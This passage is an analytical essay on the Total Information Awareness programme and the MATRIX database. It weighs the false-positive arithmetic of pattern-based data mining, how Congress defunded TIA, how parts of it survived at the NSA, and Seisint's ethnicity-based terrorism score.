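Tether also objected that critics pictured a computer fishing through data until "out pop a bunch of arrest warrants". He expected many early matches to be false. Analysts would look for independent evidence to confirm or refute each one, much as the navy upgrades a contact from possible submarine to probable and then certain. Taipale called the complaint about false positives "trite", because every investigation starts with more suspects than culprits. For him the question was whether software could shorten the list enough for ordinary detective work to identify the culprits.

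To see how much this could help, suppose investigators apply three tests in a row, each with Stanley's 99% accuracy, and their errors are independent.

| | Terrorists still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After one test | 990 | 3,000,000 |
| After two tests | 980 | 30,000 |
| After three tests | 970 | 300 |

About three flags in four are now right. But an innocent person who looks suspicious on one test will often look suspicious on the next for the same reason. A farmer who buys fertiliser in bulk, for example, may well rent trucks too. If the second and third tests each clear only 90% of the remaining innocent people, 30,000 are still flagged at the end, and about one flag in 32 is right.

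The later tests also need new information, because rerunning the same records would repeat the same mistakes. After the first test, investigators would have to collect more data on about 3 million people, nearly all of them innocent. Tether suggested that a court might have to approve the release of personal details. That is practical for 17 people but not for 3 million, given that the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approved only about 1,700 applications in 2003.

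Jensen and his colleagues offered a cleverer way to use several passes. They complained that critics imagined a system that judges each person separately, answers only yes or no, and never looks again. Their simulated system gave each person a suspicion score, then averaged it with the scores of the people they had dealings with. An innocent person who looks suspicious will usually have unsuspicious contacts, who lower the average, while the accomplices of someone in a terrorist cell raise it.

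The simulation had 1,000 groups of five people, each group with a 2% chance of being a terrorist cell. Each person had four links to others, about half of them outside the group. The second round of scores was more accurate than the first at every threshold. In another version, the system first gathered links only for the most suspicious 2% of people, and then for their contacts. This version was less accurate but still did moderately well, with complete records on only about 10% of the population.

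The simulation shows that a system need not behave like Stanley's, but it still produces too many false alarms to manage. About one simulated person in 50 was a terrorist, compared with one in 300,000 in Stanley's example. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings suggests that, at a threshold that catches half the terrorists, the first round would flag about 7% of innocent people and the second about 3%. In a country of 300 million, 3% is 9 million people. Better starting scores or more tightly knit cells would reduce the false alarms. Jensen and his colleagues meant the model only as an illustration.

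They were also candid about how the method could fail, although DARPA helped fund the work. The method offers almost no help against a lone terrorist, who has no accomplices to raise his score. A whole innocent family or circle of friends might look suspicious, and averaging their scores would then confirm the mistake. Terrorists could also stop contacting each other or use false identities.

Piatetsky-Shapiro made the most optimistic case for gathering more data. He imagined 300 million fair coins and 19 crooked ones that land heads only a quarter of the time. Thirty tosses of each coin are too few to identify the crooked ones. He estimated that after 300 tosses one could pick out a group of 2,000 that very probably included all 19, and that after 600 the group would probably contain only those 19. This works because each toss is independent and he knows in advance how a crooked coin behaves.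 Terrorists' records may not meet either condition, and he accepted that no system could find a lone terrorist who does one slightly suspicious thing. He thought TIA would test whether real terrorists leave enough suspicious traces.

Taipale agreed that nobody had yet shown the technology worked against terrorism, but thought this was a reason to continue the research. Stanley thought the near-certain loss of privacy put a heavy burden on DARPA to show the benefits. Simulated data partly resolved this conflict, because DARPA could experiment on it without looking at anyone's real life. But simulated terrorists leave only the traces their designers think of, so finding them would not show that real terrorists leave the same traces.

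### The assessments of 2006 and 2008

Jeff Jonas, whom Taipale had cited in defence of the technology, opposed using it to discover terrorists. In December 2006 he and Jim Harper published *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argued that companies can model shoppers and fraudsters because they have many examples, while terrorist attacks are few and each is planned differently. Marketers can also tolerate being wrong about most of the people they write to. This is a good answer to Taipale, who had asked why a tool "effective enough to sell books" should not be tried against terrorism.

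Jonas and Harper preferred subject-based search, which starts from known suspects and which Stanley's calculation does not cover. The government was already looking for two of the September 2001 hijackers before the attacks, and investigators could have followed links such as shared addresses to some of the others. This case suggests that data analysis might have helped without a search for suspicious patterns in everyone's records.

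After a Senate hearing in January 2007, Harper (2007) complained that Taipale had only rebutted the arguments against data mining and had never shown how it could find terrorists. He considered the evidence that it worked "not very good". One senator had mentioned a Jordanian man whom border officers turned away in 2003, partly because of a government system that assessed travellers. The man reportedly became a suicide bomber in Iraq. That may have been a success, but one case doesn't show how many harmless travellers the system flagged. Border officers can also question a traveller on the spot, which makes a false alarm much easier to check.

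The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a longer assessment in October 2008. It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically, by data mining or any other known method, was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", a conclusion that Slashdot's *Anti-Terrorist Data Mining Doesn't Work Very Well* also quotes. The council reasoned that without a well-defined threatening pattern to look for, software that searches for anomalies will mostly find harmless behaviour, and the false leads will exhaust investigators. This reasoning is close to Stanley's, and it also explains why Tether wanted experts to specify the pattern first.

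The council still thought that pattern-based data mining might help analysts decide where to send scarce investigators, provided that nobody was arrested, searched or denied rights solely because of an automated result.

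## Whether MATRIX was data mining, and how both programs ended

Congress cut off TIA's public funding five years before the National Research Council published its report, so the decision was not based on any finding about whether pattern searches worked. Parts of the program survived in the intelligence agencies. Five weeks after the vote, the ACLU warned that MATRIX was reviving the same idea in the states.

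### How Congress ended TIA

On 23 January 2003 the Senate passed Ron Wyden's amendment, whose text is in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003). The amendment gave the secretary of defense, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence 60 days to report on TIA's spending, its likely ability to predict terrorists' plans and its effect on privacy. If they missed the deadline, research money would stop unless the president certified that stopping it would endanger national security. No agency could deploy TIA or transfer any part of it to another agency until Congress passed a law specifically allowing it. The amendment exempted military operations abroad, and foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

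The Pentagon tried to stop the amendment by announcing advisory boards. The ACLU supported the boards but did not accept them as a substitute for oversight by Congress. Both houses approved a slightly modified version of the amendment on 13 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. The final law allowed 90 days for the report, which DARPA delivered on 20 May under the program's new name.

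Poindexter lost his job over a different project. In late July the *New York Times* revealed that his office was studying a futures market in which analysts could bet on likely terrorist attacks. Economists liked the idea because such markets can forecast prices and elections quite well, but it looked terrible, and the Pentagon forced him to resign less than two weeks later. The journalist Shane Harris gives this account in Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). Harris also reported that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had barred Poindexter from speaking publicly after William Safire's column about TIA, so for most of the controversy Poindexter could not publicly defend the program he had designed.

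In September the House wanted to keep Wyden's earlier compromise, which allowed research to continue. The Senate wanted to end the funding, and its negotiators prevailed, as CBS News' *Pentagon Terror Spy Lab Closed* reported. The House then approved the bill by 407 votes to 15 and the Senate by 95 to 0, according to the ACLU's *Congress Dismantles Total Information Awareness Spy Program*. The votes were on the whole defense budget, so they do not measure how many members opposed TIA.

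Section 8131 of the U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 87*, which took effect on 30 September 2003, banned spending on TIA, any successor program and the individual components that DARPA had developed. But it exempted a program of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", described only in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy these tools in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens".

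That wording protected fewer people than Wyden's January text because it replaced "persons" with "citizens", which left out permanent residents. It also limited only the deployment of the tools, so agencies could keep developing and testing them.

In the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), the negotiators ordered Poindexter's office "terminated immediately" and let DARPA keep four of its projects, which covered war games, translation and the early detection of biological attacks. The privacy software was not among them. Wyden told CBS News that "the lights have gone out" on Poindexter's program. Ted Stevens, the chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, described it more accurately, as it turned out, as moving out of DARPA rather than ending.

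### What survived in the intelligence agencies

In *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006), Harris traced two important parts of TIA to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. One was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together, and the other was Genoa II, software meant to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks.

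The evidence for the move is good. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm, had won a $19 million contract in 2002 to build the prototype. After Congress acted, one of the firm's executives told subcontractors by e-mail that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now call the work "Basketball". A Pentagon document for fiscal 2004 described Basketball in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract. Genoa II became "Topsail", and a contractor received $3.7 million for it as late as October 2005. *Newsweek* also learned from two officials that Topsail had survived, according to a passage quoted by SourceWatch. But by February 2006, the Air Force laboratory that managed the Topsail contracts said it was cancelling the project for lack of money.

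ARDA also took over the classified network where agencies had tested TIA's tools with real intelligence. It had 320 users by August 2003. ARDA renamed the network, and by December 2004 the NSA was its largest participant.

Harris found that ARDA had dropped the research on privacy protection and the plan for audit trails, the safeguards TIA's defenders had relied on most. The intelligence agencies kept the search tools without them. This supports Stanley's complaint that DARPA could not promise how others would use what it built. But it also counts against his recommendation to shut the program down, because closing Poindexter's office ended DARPA's privacy research and left the surviving work out of public view.

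It is much less clear whether the NSA used TIA's tools on Americans. After the 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the agency to monitor some communications into and out of the United States without the usual court orders. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told Harris that such a program could plausibly use tools like those TIA developed. Two former officials said the NSA had tried the tools, but one of them said the software crashed when researchers ran it on the agency's own data. In February 2006 Wyden asked intelligence chiefs whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until 2005, said he would like to answer in closed session.

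Harris's claim that Congress had stopped TIA "in name only" is too strong. He showed that important tools survived, which the exemption allowed, but he produced no evidence that anyone went on to build Poindexter's search of the whole country's purchases, travel and medical records.

The Department of Defense Inspector General reviewed TIA and did not conclude that it had violated anyone's privacy, but thought DARPA should have assessed the risks much earlier. DARPA's director wanted the review to state that the agency had not been developing a system for domestic law enforcement. The Inspector General replied that senior Pentagon officials had "clearly indicated" in briefings that both intelligence and law enforcement agencies might use TIA.

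### The charge that MATRIX rebuilt TIA

In its October 2003 brief on MATRIX, the ACLU predicted that the Big Brother it had helped defeat would return as "a band of 'Little Brothers'". MATRIX officials had told reporters that their system did no data mining. The ACLU's evidence that it did was weak at first. The project promised "factual data analysis" on its website. The ACLU called this a euphemism, noting that a House subcommittee had used the same phrase in the title of its hearings on TIA. A Florida state senator had also told Congress about software that would search the combined records for "anomalies".

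The ACLU got better evidence from more than 20 state and federal freedom of information requests, which it had begun filing that October. In January 2004 the ACLU (2004) released documents from the Pennsylvania State Police about a "data mining application, called FCIC Plus", which could look up a "terrorism factor". The FBI, the immigration service, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Secret Service had helped to develop it.

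The ACLU published more documents in February. One of the four objectives in the application for the Justice Department's $4 million grant was to develop and test "a model data mining and integration system for terrorist and other intelligence information". A presentation by the Florida police showed $1,573,500 of the grant, nearly two-fifths, set aside for data mining.

These papers contradict the officials who said that data mining was not part of the project, but they do not establish what kind of searching the officials had in mind. People used "data mining" loosely, and a police department might have meant only searching several databases at once, though the "terrorism factor" is much harder to explain that way.

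### The High Terrorist Factor score

The most revealing document came from Utah, where a state committee was deciding whether to stay in MATRIX. It was a presentation in which Seisint described a "terrorism quotient", or High Terrorist Factor score, that rated how likely a person was to be a terrorist. The company wanted to "identify potential terrorists in the general population". According to the ACLU, which published the details in May 2004, Seisint calculated the score from:

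- age and gender
- ethnicity
- credit history
- irregularities in Social Security numbers
- what people had done with their driver's licences
- how they sent and received shipments
- whether they were pilots or had associations with pilots
- closeness to "dirty" addresses or telephone numbers, meaning ones that suspects had used
- data from investigations

This was pattern-based data mining of everyone in Seisint's databases. Mother Jones' *Mining the Matrix* (2004) reported that government agents were regularly at Seisint's headquarters after the attacks and helped Hank Asher develop the profile. Seisint did not disclose which ethnicities raised a person's score, but the score plainly counted ethnicity, which people cannot change and which is not evidence of wrongdoing. Searching for suspects this way is far from individualized suspicion.

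The ACLU dated the presentation January 2003 in its text and 24 January 2004 in a note. The later date would mean that Seisint was still advertising the score six months after the MATRIX pilot began. The earlier date is probably right, because a news agency report carried by CBS News described the presentation as "dated January 2003 and marked confidential". It also fits with a briefing on MATRIX that Asher and Florida's governor, Jeb Bush, gave Vice President Cheney that month while they were seeking federal money. Krouse placed the scoring itself earlier, in the weeks after the 2001 attacks.

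Seisint's evidence that the score worked was weak. The company had based it on what investigators knew about the 19 hijackers. After "testing and refining", the score picked out five of them in Florida's records, all among the 80 people with the highest scores. But the company had adjusted the score using the same men it then found. A fair test would have used terrorists whose data had played no part in the design, and as Herb Edelstein had pointed out about TIA, there were hardly any.

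Seisint gave the FBI, the immigration service, the Secret Service and the Florida police the 120,000 names with the highest scores. Even if the list had included all 1,000 terrorists that Stanley assumed there were, 119 of every 120 people on it would have been innocent. The company said that the list led to "several arrests within one week" and that the scoring led to many more. Even 100 arrests would be only one per 1,200 names, and an arrest does not show that someone is a terrorist. The ACLU asked how many of the people arrested were convicted, and how many immigrants the government had detained or deported because of the list.

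### What MATRIX did once it was running

Bill Shrewsbury, a Seisint executive, said that the system no longer used the scoring and that the company no longer had the intelligence data it had used in demonstrations. In the Associated Press' *Crime database project released statistical list of suspects*, officials said that privacy concerns had kept the scoring out of the final system.

The Florida police told Congress in July 2004 that investigators searched only public and state-owned records, which they could already get without a subpoena. This does not rule out data mining, because a computer can look for suspicious patterns in public records too. Guy Tunnell, the head of the Florida police, gave a more relevant answer when he said that officers would use MATRIX only in response to intelligence about a threat or as part of an actual criminal investigation.

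The ACLU had asked the DHS Privacy Office to investigate, and in December 2006 the office largely agreed with Tunnell. It concluded that MATRIX was not a "data mining" program for finding suspicious patterns among people nobody suspected. Officers had used it only to follow leads in particular investigations or to prevent a crime they had information about.

This is the best evidence about how the police used MATRIX, but it has gaps. The Privacy Office did not mention the High Terrorist Factor score or the list of 120,000 names, and it blamed some of the confusion on "misinformation" from the project's early days. It took its figures from the nonprofit that administered the project, which knew of only three states that had audited their own use, so an officer who misused the system might well have escaped notice.

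The ACLU's best evidence to the contrary was a May 2003 document that justified giving Seisint the contract without competitive bidding. It praised the company's ability to combine records "while applying the 'terrorism quotient' in all cases", and officials were still sending it to states in January 2004. The ACLU also noticed that nobody seemed to have recorded a decision to stop the scoring. These are good reasons to doubt the officials' assurances, but the document described what Seisint could do two months before the pilot began, so it cannot show what police officers did afterwards.

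The ACLU was therefore right about how MATRIX began. With the government's help, Seisint had mined data to find terrorists, and officials chose the company partly for that reason, so their denials were at best misleading. But the ACLU did not show that the police later used MATRIX this way, so its claim that MATRIX was a data mining program "just like TIA" is unproven for the system they used.

In February 2004 the ACLU also claimed that MATRIX had little to do with terrorism, since only one of the 15 uses listed in a Florida promotional pamphlet involved it. The Privacy Office's figures strongly support this claim. Only 2.6% of the cases that police investigated with MATRIX concerned terrorism, and most of the rest involved fraud, robbery and other ordinary crimes. But the same figures weaken the ACLU's comparison with TIA, because officers investigating robberies were mostly not looking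 for unknown terrorists. They also suggest that DHS made little direct use of the system, since its 17 licensed investigators in Florida ran 11 searches in total.

### The end of MATRIX

Eleven states had left by August 2004. The dates in the ACLU's *State-by-State Breakdown on Participation in MATRIX* (2004) come mostly from news reports, so some states may have decided a little earlier.

| Month | States that withdrew |
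|---|---|
| May 2003 | Texas |
| September 2003 | California |
| October 2003 | Alabama, Kentucky, Louisiana, Oregon, South Carolina |
| January 2004 | Georgia, Utah |
| March 2004 | New York, Wisconsin |

Wisconsin left only a month after joining. Michigan was still taking part in August 2004, when the state's ACLU affiliate and a former governor sued the state police over MATRIX. By April 2005 Michigan had left too, and only Connecticut, Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania remained.

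The ACLU's documents cannot have caused most of these departures, because seven of the eleven states had left before it filed its first records request on 20 October 2003 or published its first brief ten days later. The earlier fight over TIA may have made the states nervous, but they also had practical reasons. Texas estimated that membership would eventually cost it more than $1.7 million a year. States initially had to send their records to Seisint, which may have broken their own privacy laws, and Georgia's motor vehicle department was worried about security. In April 2004 the board decided to let each state keep its own data, which dealt with part of this problem, but a year later none of the eleven states had returned.

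The ACLU probably had more influence on states that were still undecided. In early 2004 it listed eight states that had shown interest or might join, including Arizona, Minnesota and Tennessee, and none was participating that August. After its Iowa affiliate wrote to the governor about reports that the state intended to join, Iowa said it was not interested. Cost could also have deterred these states, but by then any governor who joined could expect a public fight over privacy.

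The Privacy Office thought MATRIX failed "in large part" because it had no comprehensive privacy policy from the start. The board adopted one only in November 2003, four months into the pilot, by which time the first seven states had left. In February 2005 the board consulted privacy experts, who considered MATRIX valuable for ordinary police work but thought its promoters had "over-sold" it as a way of finding terrorists through patterns. The board then required officers to enter a case name before each search, which would have made later audits easier. An earlier policy would surely have reduced the suspicion, but it would not have lowered Texas's costs or changed any state's law.

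A shortage of money probably also helped end MATRIX. Organisers expected it to cost $34 million a year, but the federal government had given it $12 million in total. By early 2004, according to the ACLU, more than $9 million of that had gone to Seisint. Without new grants, the few remaining states would have had to pay for a network that covered less and less of the country. On present evidence, money cannot be the whole explanation, because the agreement with DHS ran until the end of 2005 and the Privacy Office did not mention a shortage.

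The states lost access to the shared system on 15 April 2005. LexisNexis, which had bought Seisint in September 2004, signed separate contracts with Florida and Ohio that let police in each state keep using the search software on that state's own records.
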